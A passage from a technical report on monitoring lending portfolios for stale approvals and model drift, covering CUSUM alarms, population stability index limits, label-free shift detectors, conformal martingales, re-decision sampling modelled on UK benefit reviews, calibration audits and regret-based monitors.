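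Clients in the same trade often change together. If flour prices or a recession cut every bakery's receipts by £5,000, hundreds of charts may raise alarms within a few months. Comparing each bakery with the average of its peers would prevent these alarms, but the lender would then miss a fall that might have put every approval out of date. Because each bakery repays its debt from its own receipts, the lender also needs to compare those receipts with their level at approval. It can use the peer comparison to decide whether to investigate one client or the whole trade.

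Pooling the data can also reveal a shared change that is too small to find in any one account. A fall of £1,250 a month, a quarter of a standard deviation, would take an average of 77 months to detect in one bakery with h = 4. Across 100 bakeries with independent monthly variation, the same fall moves the group average by 2.5 of its own standard deviations, and the chart detects it in less than three months. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that a group alarm can come sooner because it doesn't have to identify which clients have changed.

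### Slow declines and clients who know the rule

CUSUM is slow to detect gradual changes. If the bakery's receipts fall by £250 every month, the monthly shortfall first exceeds the £2,500 allowance in the eleventh month. Ignoring random variation, the score passes 4 in the 23rd month, when receipts are down to £34,250. With a six-month moving baseline, the shortfall would never exceed £875, so the score would not build up. To catch slow declines, the lender can also set a fixed minimum for receipts, based on what the bakery needs to repay its debt.

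A client who knows the rule can exploit the same weakness. Someone laundering money could increase payments in small steps and wait for a moving baseline to catch up. A struggling business owner could transfer £5,000 a month from a personal account into the business so that total receipts look normal. The Nykredit researchers add up all of a borrower's accounts partly because transfers between them can look like spending. A lender can prevent the simplest use of such transfers to hide a decline by excluding money from the owner's own accounts, if it knows which accounts those are.

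Launderers may also split a large sum into many small payments, a practice called structuring. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) addresses this by counting and totalling each account's transactions over the past hour, day and week. A client who keeps each hour's total low may still stand out over a week. The study also measures how many different people an account deals with and how regular the gaps between payments are, because it is harder to look normal on several measures at once than to stay below one limit.

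A client can mix suspicious activity with a much larger amount of normal business. In *AMLgentex* (2025), a simulation of 100,000 bank accounts, the 1,850 accounts that launder money also make ordinary payments.

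## What population drift measures show and miss

Many lenders also monitor the whole portfolio. Each month a dashboard compares the current mix of clients with the mix used to build the lender's scoring model, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. These comparisons are easy to run because they don't require new documents or outcomes, which can take a year or more to arrive. The evidence on them comes from statistical models, and none of the studies below tested language-model agents.

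### The population stability index

The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call something of an industry standard. The lender divides its clients into score bands. For each band i it takes the expected share of clients, e_i, usually from the data behind the model, and the actual share today, a_i. Then

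PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i/e_i).

A band adds nothing to the PSI if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share rises or falls. Under a rule of thumb from the credit-scoring author Edward Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. Some firms use a single alarm threshold of 0.2.

Suppose a lender has 100,000 clients, with 20% in each of five bands, and 2% of all clients drop from the best band to the worst. The best band now holds 18% of clients and the worst holds 22%, so

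PSI = −0.02 × ln(0.18/0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.22/0.20) = 0.004.

PSI is about 0.004, one twenty-fifth of the lower threshold of 0.1, although 2,000 clients have moved from the lowest-risk band to the highest. For small moves like this one, PSI is roughly 10d², where d is the share of all clients who moved, so it barely responds to the first few thousand. About 9,600 clients in total would have to make the same move for PSI to reach 0.1, and 14,200, or 71% of the lowest-risk band, for it to reach 0.25.

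The population stability index (PSI) measures only the net change in each risk band's share of clients. If 2,000 clients fall from the best band to the worst in a month and another 2,000 climb from the worst to the best, every band keeps the share it started with and PSI is zero, even though 4,000 clients have changed bands.

The lender can find these moves by rescoring its clients and counting how many have moved between each pair of bands since approval. If the dashboard uses the scores stored at approval instead, no client ever changes band, and PSI reflects only the clients who join or leave.

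### Changes that PSI misreads

Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that population drift measures such as PSI do not identify factors outside the scorecard. If the lender's model uses receipts, debts and years in business, thousands of its clients could each come to depend on one buyer for most of their sales without any effect on PSI.

PSI can also rise when nobody's risk has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign. Every potential customer now has an extra enquiry, so many look riskier. PSI cannot distinguish this from a real change in the population, so somebody has to investigate.

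Lenders often calculate PSI for each input as well as for the final score, because one can change without the other. Suppose half of a lender's clients have high debts and half have low incomes. At first, the clients with high debts have high incomes, so everyone gets a middling score. Later, the clients with high debts have low incomes. Neither input's PSI has moved, but the scores have split into very good and very bad, so the score's PSI is large.

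The same pattern can appear when a supplier has updated the model but the clients haven't changed. The lender can tell which has happened by running the old model on the current files. If it still gives the old scores, the pattern comes from the update rather than from a change in the clients.

Averages are even less informative than PSI. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two unstable inputs, one pushing predicted defaults up and the other pushing them down. An analyst who looks only at the average predicted default rate would wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

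### Small groups and false alarms

A lender can make PSI more sensitive by calculating it separately for each group of clients, as long as the groups are large enough. If the 2,000 clients who dropped from the best band to the worst all belong to a group of 20,000 food suppliers, also spread evenly over five bands before the drop, then PSI for that group is 0.11, compared with 0.004 for all clients together.

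Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often drift monitors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. On each of 30 simulated days, the experiment drew a random batch from census records of about 30,000 adults, with 14 features each, and compared it with the full set, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated this with five random seeds for batches of 50 to 500 people. PSI used ten bands and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The table compares PSI with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with a classifier trained to tell the new batch from the old data.

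| People in each daily batch | PSI: false-alarm days out of 30 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Random variation explains much of this. With k bands and m clients, PSI averages about (k − 1)/m even if the population hasn't changed. With ten bands and 50 clients, the average is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold, and any of the 14 features can cross it by chance. With 300 clients, the average is 0.03. A lender that checks PSI on each day's 50 new approvals would get an alarm almost every day, while one that waits for 300 would get very few.

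Singh also tested real changes by gradually adding between 5 and 20 years to people's ages, with 200 people a day. PSI raised an alarm on 40% of the days with drift for the smallest change and 84% for the largest. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did so on 30% and 90%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features together, never detected the change at its default settings.

The PSI result is more trustworthy than the comparison with the other tests. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many run at once, greatly reduced false alarms, but the full results show the same counts with and without it at every batch size. A test at the stated 5% level should also give false alarms on about 1.5 days in 30, and these tests averaged at most 0.6. The software may already have been using a stricter threshold than the one Singh describes.

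Significance tests have the opposite problem in large portfolios, because they can flag very small changes. If the lender treats its 100,000 clients as a random sample, a standard chi-squared test would flag a net move of only about 310 clients from the best band to the worst. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss this weakness and suggest measuring the size of the change instead. One such measure is the overlap between the two distributions, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band. The overlap in the first example is 98%, which means at least 2% of clients changed band. That is easier to interpret than a PSI of 0.004.

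### Eleven years of LendingClub loans

Solozobov tested what such monitors detect over a long period. The study used 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 2008 to 2018 and trained a simple model, a logistic regression, on the roughly 5,700 loans from 2008. It then applied that model unchanged to each of the next ten years. Four monitors compared each year with 2008 or with a fixed limit:

- PSI of the model's scores, with an alarm above 0.25.
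- PSI of the inputs, such as income, debt and credit score, with an alarm above 0.25.
- Entropy, which is high when the model's predictions are close to even odds, with an alarm above 0.5.
- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of how confident the model was, with an alarm above 0.15.

Solozobov first ran the monitors on the real data.

| Year | Default rate | Score PSI | Input PSI | Entropy | Confidence gap | Monitors in alarm |
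|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.611 | 0.069 | 2 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.243 | 1.402 | 0.641 | 0.152 | 3 |
| 2012 | 16% | 0.489 | 1.647 | 0.701 | 0.261 | 4 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 | 4 |
| 2016 | 24% | 0.697 | 1.388 | 0.716 | 0.297 | 4 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.817 | 1.683 | 0.716 | 0.313 | 4 |

Two monitors were in alarm within a year, and all four were in alarm from 2012 to the end. LendingClub's borrowers had changed, but the alarms don't establish that the model had become worse, because Solozobov doesn't report its accuracy year by year. The size of the readings is also a poor guide, since all four fell between 2013 and 2016 while the default rate rose from 16% to 24%.

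At least one threshold also looks badly chosen for credit. A model that correctly gave every borrower a 15% chance of default would have an entropy of 0.61, which is high enough to keep the alarm on permanently without any drift. The threshold would suit card fraud better, where a 3.5% fraud rate gives an entropy of 0.22.

Solozobov then altered the data in three ways, each stronger in later years:

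1. Covariate shift. The study added random noise to income, debt-to-income ratio and use of revolving credit, starting at 0.3 of each input's standard deviation and rising to 2.0.
2. Mixed drift. It added the same noise and also flipped the recorded outcome, from repaid to default or the reverse, for 2% to 20% of loans.
3. Pure concept drift. It left the inputs alone and flipped the outcome for 3% to 25% of loans.

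The noise raised the input PSI by up to 1.84 and the score PSI by up to 0.92 compared with the same year's unaltered data. It changed the number of monitors in alarm only in 2011, when it pushed the score PSI over its threshold a year early. From 2012, every monitor was already in alarm without the noise. A lender using a live dashboard would also have no unaltered data for comparison, so in 2013 they would have seen an input PSI of 1.94 without knowing that it would have been 1.89 without the noise.

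Mixed drift and covariate shift gave identical readings in every year. Pure concept drift gave exactly the same readings as the unaltered data, even with a quarter of all outcomes reversed.

A companion study by Solozobov repeated the test on 590,540 online payments over 182 days, using three types of monitor. These data were much more stable to begin with. The monitors detected covariate and mixed drift in every period and again missed pure concept drift.

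### Why the monitors could not detect concept drift

The result for pure concept drift was certain before Solozobov ran the experiment. All four monitors calculate their readings from the inputs and the model's predictions. The experiment didn't change the inputs, so the predictions, which depend only on the inputs, didn't change either. As Solozobov acknowledges, the zero difference mainly confirms that the software wasn't using outcomes by mistake.

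A program that reads only client files cannot detect a change in default risk that leaves those files unchanged, however sophisticated it is. For example, two lenders could have identical files even though firms with a dominant buyer default at a rate of 12% at the first and 28% at the second. The program would produce the same result for both. It would therefore also miss a rise from 12% to 28% at a single lender over a year if the files stayed the same.

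Real concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. In a recession, firms default more often at a given level of debt, and their debts also rise. A monitor may flag the rise in debt, and the lender may discover the higher default rate when it investigates. That is useful, but the size of the shift in debt does not indicate how much the default rate at a given level of debt has changed.

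A lender can overcome this limit only with more information. It could add an input, such as how often large buyers have dropped their suppliers in the past quarter. It could also use early signs of the outcome, such as late payments, or count complaints and staff overrides. Solozobov's companion study rates several of these sources as moderately useful for detecting concept drift.

The study gives the same rating to disagreement between two models, which is harder to justify. If neither model changes and the inputs keep the same distribution, they will disagree as often as before. Their disagreement can reveal pure concept drift only if the lender has retrained one of them on newer outcomes, and then the information comes from those outcomes.

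### Estimating the model's errors without outcomes

Another weakness of PSI, which researchers have had more success addressing, is that it responds to any change in the population, including changes the model handles well. A better monitor would raise an alarm only when the model is making more mistakes.

The simplest way to estimate how often a model is wrong is to assume its probabilities are correct. If it gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% chance of default, the lender would expect five defaults, and can estimate the model's error rate from such figures. Under concept drift the probabilities are wrong, so the estimate usually makes the model look better than it is.

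Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first one will fail. Their method has four steps:

1. Take past cases with known outcomes, calculate the main model's error on each, and train the second model to predict the size of that error from the client's characteristics.
2. On other past cases, choose one cut-off for a large actual error and another for a large predicted error. The search looks for the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags.
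3. Apply the second model to each new client and keep a running share of those it flags.
4. Subtract the share of wrong flags found in step 2 and a margin for chance. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the original share of correct flags plus its own margin.

Suppose the second model flags 10% of past borrowers, made up of 8% for whom the main model made large errors and 2% flagged by mistake. If the margins add up to three percentage points, the alarm goes off when the flagged share of new clients passes 13%. The margins allow for repeated checking, so the lender can check after every new client without exceeding its limit on false alarms.

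The second model can be inaccurate, because it only has to rank most large errors above most small ones. In the main tests, on four datasets including one on home-equity credit, its predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Amoukou and colleagues removed groups from the training data, such as most people above the median on one characteristic, and then gradually brought them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67% of the shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

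Natural changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on US census data from 2014 to predict whether people in a state earned over $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, it detected a shift about 430 people after the change. An alarm from this method is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

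Its guarantee against false alarms depends on wrong flags not becoming more common after the change. That condition held in only about half of the experiments, although where it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point. If wrong flags in the example rose from 2% of borrowers to 6%, the total could pass 13% even if large errors didn't increase.

There is no matching guarantee against missed shifts. The second model was trained on old outcomes and uses only the client's characteristics, so it has the same limit in detecting concept drift. If firms with a dominant buyer begin to default at 28% instead of 12%, it still flags the same firms as before.

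### WATCH: betting that something has changed

The main test in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) needs the true outcome of every case it checks. Solozobov discusses the method alongside label-free ones, though only its secondary test works without outcomes.

The main test compares the model's error on each new case with its errors on past cases. Suppose a model predicts that a firm will receive £40,000 next month, but the firm receives £35,000, an error of £5,000. If 5% of past errors were at least that large, the new case gets a p-value of 0.05. As long as nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

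The software then bets imaginary money against that even spread, and its running total is called a conformal test martingale. For example, it can start with £1 and bet on small p-values by multiplying its money by 1.5 − p after each case. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, gains and losses cancel on average, so the chance of the money ever reaching £100 is at most 1%. A model that has become worse produces many small p-values, and the money grows quickly. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would take it past £100.

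An ordinary version of the test also raises alarms for harmless changes. WATCH therefore runs the secondary test on the inputs alone. When that test finds a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old clients from new ones and uses it to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new clients. If the lender has begun to approve younger firms, WATCH compares the prediction errors for those firms mostly with the errors for young firms in the past.

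Which of the two tests reacts suggests what has changed. If only the input test reacts, the population has changed but the model still works. If only the main test reacts, the cause is probably concept drift. If both react, WATCH attributes the problem to clients too different from any in the past data. In a recession that diagnosis could be wrong, because clients and outcomes may change at the same time.

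The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the next case doesn't depend on the order in which earlier cases arrived. Prinster and colleagues added the second condition in a later version of their paper, after finding that their theorem was wrong without it. They say the condition holds automatically in the setting they tested, so their experimental results are still valid.

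In a test on medical spending data, the ordinary martingale raised needless alarms after a harmless change in the population, and WATCH didn't. WATCH detected harmful concept drift after an average of 116 cases on the medical data, 190 on bicycle hire and 173 on superconducting materials. A method that tracks the model's losses directly, with the same limit on false alarms, needed between 537 and 803 cases. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's weighting reduced needless alarms but didn't speed up detection.

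None of these datasets involved lending, and the delays are measured only in cases with known outcomes. A lender that learns the outcomes of 1,000 loans a month could collect 116 outcomes in a few days. But if those outcomes took a year to arrive, the test would be detecting a problem with loans approved a year earlier.

### A shift can be harmless to the model but not to the lender

Both methods define harm as a loss of accuracy. In the earlier example of covariate shift, firms with a dominant buyer rose from 10% to 30% of clients, but the model's estimates stayed accurate. WATCH would ideally adapt to this shift without raising an alarm, even though a lender with 100,000 clients would have 1,600 more defaults a year.

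In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs an extreme case in which an input and an outcome both follow normal distributions, and the monitor has an exact model of how the outcome depends on the input. The average input then shifts by 20 standard deviations and the average outcome by 10, as that relationship predicts. The martingale doesn't grow, and the predictions stay as accurate as before. A shift of only two standard deviations in each, which breaks the relationship, sends the martingale above 10^255. The paper describes an enormous change in P(X) with no change in P(Y|X), which is the opposite of concept drift, although Solozobov cites it as a formal account of the blind spot for concept drift.

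PSI does better here if the lender records whether each firm has a dominant buyer. A rise in the share of such firms from 10% to 30% gives that input a PSI of 0.27, above the higher threshold. A lender that replaced PSI with a monitor of model accuracy would lose this warning, so it should keep both and label them differently. PSI helps the lender check whether it has the clients it planned for, while WATCH helps it check whether its estimates for them are still right.

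### Counting clients instead of comparing shares

A population stability index (PSI) alarm shows that the mix of clients differs from what the lender expected, but not which approvals have gone stale. A low PSI is even less informative, because thousands of clients may have changed in ways that cancel out or that the model doesn't record.

The dashboard would be more useful if it used the assumption table from earlier in the report. For each assumption, it can show how many clients meet it, how many breach it and how many the lender hasn't been able to check. For the 30% limit on the largest buyer, that might be 88,400 clients within the limit, 3,100 above it and 8,500 with no ledger in the past 45 days. It should also show how many clients crossed the limit in each direction during the month, because 400 new breaches and 400 recoveries would leave the total unchanged. Staff can open the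 list of clients behind each number and find individual cases such as the bakery.

These counts still depend on the 30% limit being the right one, which the lender can check only against outcomes or fresh evidence.

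## Testing whether approved limits still fit the risk

A lender can test approved limits directly by reassessing a random sample of clients. It collects new evidence on each client and checks whether that evidence would justify the same limits today. This re-decision sample can reveal changes that the lender never recorded, which the population stability index and other label-free monitors can't detect. The lender also gets results in weeks, without waiting for loan outcomes.

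### Deciding 400 clients again

The lender's procedure has five steps:

1. It lists every client with an approval in force on a chosen date, including dormant clients and those it reviewed last month, and draws the sample at random from that list.
2. It collects fresh evidence for each assumption behind the approval instead of copying figures from the file.
3. It gives the evidence to a reviewer who doesn't know the client's current limit, risk grade or review history. A credit-bureau file may show the lender's own loan, so somebody has to remove that entry first.
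4. The reviewer sets terms from scratch under today's policy, including how far an agent may raise the limit without asking.
5. Somebody else compares those terms with the ones in force and counts the refusals, lower limits, unchanged limits and higher limits.

Hiding the old decision from reviewers makes it harder for them to defer to it. The Barclays manager who worked out Stunt & Co's real turnover knew the client's risk rating, which stayed low.

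If the reviewers would now refuse 28 of 400 clients, the estimated rate is 7%. The usual 95% interval for a rate p in a sample of n clients is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which here runs from about 4.5% to 9.5%. For a lender with 100,000 clients, that is about 4,500 to 9,500 clients who would now be refused. At £150 a review, the sample costs £60,000, and halving the width of the interval would take four times as many clients.

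The formula fails when the reviewers refuse no clients, because it then gives an interval of zero width. If the true refusal rate were 1%, the chance of finding no refusals among 300 clients would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A lender that finds none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

Some of the 28 refusals may have nothing to do with a change in the client, since two reviewers can disagree about the same file. To measure this, the lender can have other reviewers decide the same 400 cases from the original evidence, with the dates removed. Suppose they refuse 12 clients, 8 of whom also fail on the fresh evidence. Then 20 clients fail only on the fresh evidence and 4 only on the original, so the net effect of the fresh evidence is 16 clients, or 4%, with an interval of about 1.6% to 6.4%. The 12 refusals on the original evidence point to inconsistent reviewers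 or a policy that has become stricter since approval.

A simple random sample contains few of the largest clients. If 2% of clients hold 40% of the lending, a sample of 400 will include about eight of them. The lender can sample large clients more heavily, then weight the results to correct for this when it calculates the overall rate.

### A re-decision sample for a whole country

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has reviewed samples of benefit claims since 1995. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) reports that a separate team of specially trained staff reviewed 13,043 randomly selected claims for the latest estimates, including 3,998 for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. DWP distinguishes these reviews from its fraud investigations, which often start from a tip-off or a risk indicator and so cover only cases somebody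 already suspected.

A lender should decide in advance which review outcomes it will count. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that the claimant had no entitlement in 7.0% of the Universal Credit reviews. But 21 in 100 claims were overpaid, 2 in 100 were underpaid, and overpayments came to 8.5% of spending. A lender that counted only outright refusals would similarly miss the clients who should keep a smaller limit.

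Until the financial year ending in 2022, DWP checked State Pension claims using only the information it already held. When it began contacting pensioners and reviewing the whole claim, it found new types of error.

Some clients won't reply, and a lender would do better to report them separately than to count them all as refusals. If a Universal Credit claimant doesn't supply the evidence and the claim ends, DWP assumes fraud and checks again after four months for new information. It recently began to remove the assumed fraud when returning claimants supply the missing evidence, which took £130 million off its fraud estimate for 2024–25. If 40 of a lender's 400 sampled clients sent nothing and reviewers refused 28 of the rest, the true number of refusals in the sample would be between 28 and 68, or 7% to 17%.

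DWP's headline overpayment figures exclude money paid to claimants whom it wouldn't reasonably expect to have known to report a change. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the headline figure was £660 million and the excluded amount was another £1,030 million. The exclusion is fair when deciding whom to blame, but a lender should count both groups because an assumption is stale whoever is at fault.

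Such samples can have serious consequences for the organisation being measured. Britain's public auditor, the NAO, qualified its opinion on DWP's accounts because of fraud and error in benefit spending (*DWP Report on Accounts*, 2026). In the United States, states review samples of food-aid cases and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) verifies their error rates, according to Ballotpedia. Grocery Dive reports that the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, and that all but ten states were above 6%. USDA says states at or above that level will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. States therefore have a financial reason to find fewer errors. A lending team whose budget depends on its own re-decision sample would have the same incentive, so an outsider should recheck part of that sample.

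### Comparing losses by evidence age

A re-decision sample tests clients against the current policy, so it can't show whether the policy is still right. The second bakery, whose largest buyer's share is just under the 30% ceiling, would pass again even if that ceiling had become too high.

The lender needs outcome data to check the policy and the model. It can take all its clients on a past date, record each one's predicted loss and evidence age on that date, and compare the predictions with actual losses over the next 12 months. The numbers below are invented, and losses are shown as percentages of the amount lent.

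| Evidence age at the start | Predicted loss | Actual loss, lender A | Actual loss, lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 6 to 12 months | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 12 to 24 months | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

Lender A's predictions are accurate when its evidence is fresh and get worse as the evidence ages, which suggests that its facts about clients have gone stale. Lender B's predictions are about one percentage point too low however old its evidence is, so the problem probably lies in its model or policy, and collecting new documents wouldn't help much. Clients with fresh evidence also change during the year, but a model trained on 12-month outcomes already allows for that.

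Small differences may be due to chance. Among 2,000 clients who each have a 2% chance of default, the lender should expect between 28 and 52 defaults in most years, or 1.4% to 2.6%. Losses vary even more than defaults because one large client can account for most of a group's losses.

Evidence age is also related to other things that affect losses:

- Lenders often review the clients they consider safe least often. A rating that was wrong from the start can then look like one that went stale.
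- Clients who ask for a higher limit have fresh evidence, but some of them ask because they are short of cash.
- Clients with old evidence may have joined under an older policy or in a better economy. If nobody has reviewed them since approval, their evidence age equals the time since approval, and the data can't separate the two effects.
- Some of the clients who changed most have already defaulted or left, so those who remain make old evidence look safer than it is.

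Comparing clients with the same rating and approval year removes some of these differences. Bringing some reviews forward at random removes more of them, although any cuts the lender then makes to limits will affect the outcomes.

### Correct order, wrong probabilities

A lender can miss a gap like lender B's if it checks only whether its model still ranks borrowers correctly. The usual measure of ranking, the AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

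The LendingClub models that Shoeibi and colleagues tested still ranked borrowers well after the models' predicted default probabilities had become too low. If every borrower's odds of default rise by the same factor, their ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Shoeibi and colleagues designed an audit to separate this kind of error from a deeper change in what predicts default. They fixed five tests, their thresholds and the rules for interpreting them before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick a convenient explanation afterwards. They trained three types of statistical model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016.

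| Question | Result for the 2016 loans |
|---|---|
| Do the old models still rank borrowers as well? | Yes, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.66, slightly higher than for 2013 loans |
| Would models trained on 2016 loans rank them better? | Only slightly, by 0.008 to 0.016 |
| Do predicted probabilities match default rates? | No, they are off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average |
| Has the link between each input and default changed? | Moderately for numerical inputs, little for categories |
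| Would the audit notice an artificial change? | Clearly only for the largest one, and only with one type of model |

The researchers then multiplied each model's predicted odds by a single factor so that its average prediction matched the actual default rate. This cut the calibration error to between 0.5 and 2.9 percentage points. Under the audit's rules, that pattern points to a change in the overall level of risk, which a lender might address by recalibrating the model before considering retraining. But the correction used the 2016 outcomes, so no lender could have applied it when making those loans.

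Part of the rise in defaults may not be real, because the dataset leaves out loans that were still being repaid when it was compiled. This could exaggerate the default rate among newer loans. If 100 recent loans included 15 that had defaulted, 25 repaid early and 60 still running, the dataset would keep only the first 40 and show a default rate of 37.5%. Shoeibi and colleagues couldn't check for this because the data don't include the length of the loans or the date their status was recorded.

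The audit could also have missed a smaller change in what predicts default. To test this, the researchers changed some outcomes according to a rule based on borrowers' debts and credit scores. The audit responded clearly when they changed 9.2% of outcomes, but not when they changed 4.6%. The study covers one lender and no AI agents, but its main lesson is that a lender should compare predicted and actual default rates within each score band as well as checking the ranking.

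### A running test of a risk limit

A lender that repeats an ordinary significance test every week will eventually get a false alarm by chance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the lender checks. Like WATCH in the previous section, the test uses imaginary bets, here against the claim that the expected loss stays at or below a limit ε.

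The money starts at M₀ = 1. After each outcome, the software updates it:

M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)).

Here z_t is the loss on a scale from 0 to 1, for example 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The bet size λ_t must be at least 0 and less than 1/ε, and may depend only on earlier outcomes. The software raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false-alarm probability the lender will accept.

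Suppose the lender sets a limit of a 5% default rate, always bets 1, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each default then multiplies the money by 1.95, each repayment multiplies it by 0.95, and the alarm goes off when the money reaches 20. At a default rate of exactly 5%, gains and losses cancel on average. If the rate rises to 10% at the start, the alarm goes off after about 145 outcomes, compared with about 480 if it rises to 8%.

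If the expected loss, given everything seen so far, never exceeds ε, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This guarantee doesn't require the outcomes to be independent or the lender to know what kind of shift to expect. There is no similar guarantee that the test will detect a breach quickly.

As with some of the detectors for single clients, a long good history can slow detection. In the example, 500 loans with a 3% default rate would typically shrink the money to less than a millionth. If the rate then rose to 10%, the money would take about 720 more outcomes to get back to 1. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by betting nothing while past losses average below the limit and using only recent outcomes to set the bet. A shorter window reacts faster but makes false alarms more likely.

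A lender can use the method to test each possible cut-off separately, such as accepting borrowers with predicted risks of up to 4%, 6% or 8%, and see which ones the evidence has ruled out. The guarantee applies to each cut-off separately and doesn't cover a lender that keeps switching to whichever looks best. A lender that currently stops at 6% has no outcomes for borrowers with predicted risks between 6% and 8%, so it can't test the 8% cut-off.

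Label delay can also cause false alarms, because defaults come in before good outcomes. The lender should therefore enter loans in the order it approved them, once each has had its full year, rather than entering outcomes as they arrive.

Timans and colleagues tested the method on photographs, satellite images and data from a ship's turbine, but not on loans. It detected breaches sooner than the other methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms. A simple running average of losses often reacted earlier but gave too many false alarms.

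### Tracking how decisions respond to costs

A system's decisions can also change after an update, even if its clients haven't. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes detecting this by tracking the covariance between costs and decisions. A system that trims limits slightly when expected losses rise has a small negative covariance. If retraining makes it cut limits sharply for the same rise, the covariance becomes much more negative.

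The monitor is based on regret, the extra cost of acting on the average case instead of the actual one. Suppose the net cost of approving a client is equally likely to be anywhere from −£200 (a profit) to £100. The average is −£50, so a lender that knew only the average would approve everyone. One client in three would cost it money, £50 on average, so the regret is about £17 averaged over all clients.

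Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, proves an exact link between the two quantities. Let c be the cost, μ its average, and π(c) the best decision at that cost. Write c_s = μ + s(c − μ), which shrinks the cost towards its average when s is below 1. Then

Regret = −∫₀¹ Cov(c_s, π(c_s))/s ds.

The proof uses the lowest total cost the system can achieve for each value of the cost c. If the system makes the best decision, a small rise in c raises that total in proportion to the decision, such as the amount lent. Adding up these small changes between the average and actual values of c gives the exact saving from knowing the actual value.

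Regret is therefore never greater than −Cov(c, π(c)), which the lender can estimate from past costs and decisions alone. In the example, this limit is about £33, twice the true regret. Regret is exactly half the limit when decisions change in proportion to costs. For most approve-or-decline rules, the lender needs the full integral, which requires rerunning the system with only the costs changed.

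The proof covers systems that choose the decision with the lowest total cost, where that total rises in proportion to c and its other parts stay fixed. A language model that writes a credit memo may not choose decisions this way. The proof also doesn't show how quickly a monitor will detect a change, or that a change in covariance means the loans have become riskier.

Aldridge and Krawciw tested their detection method only on synthetic data. In a simulated trading system, they made the system's decisions six times as sensitive to cost, starting at period 300. The version of the method that reruns the system raised an alarm after 7 periods, while the version that uses only observed costs and decisions took 55 periods. Across 810 further simulations with different settings, the first version detected every change, and the second was about three times slower.

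A simulated fraud model was harder to monitor. After retraining, it wrongly declined 25% of legitimate customers in one group, up from 11%, while the rate of wrongful declines for everyone else fell to 5%. The overall decline rate stayed the same, and neither it nor total fraud losses raised an alarm. The ratio of regret to covariance raised one after 13 batches of 1,000 transactions. Across 810 further simulations, this ratio detected 79% of the changes. Calculating it also requires outcomes, which arrive weeks later when customers dispute charges.

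The monitor can detect a departure from the approved policy, but not a policy that was wrong from the start or has since become unsuitable. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which in 2022 wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal held the airline liable. The error had probably been there since launch, so comparing the chatbot with its own past behaviour would not have revealed it. Similarly, an agent that in July still applied the March policy to the bakery's March ledger would look stable.

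### When a cut changes the outcome

A lender can't tell from the outcome alone whether it was right to cut a limit. Suppose it learns about the bakery's dominant buyer in July and cuts the limit from £50,000 to £20,000. If the bakery is still paying a year later, the risk may have been small, or the cut may have helped contain it. If the bakery defaults, it may have lost the buyer, or the cut may have left it without enough cash to buy flour.

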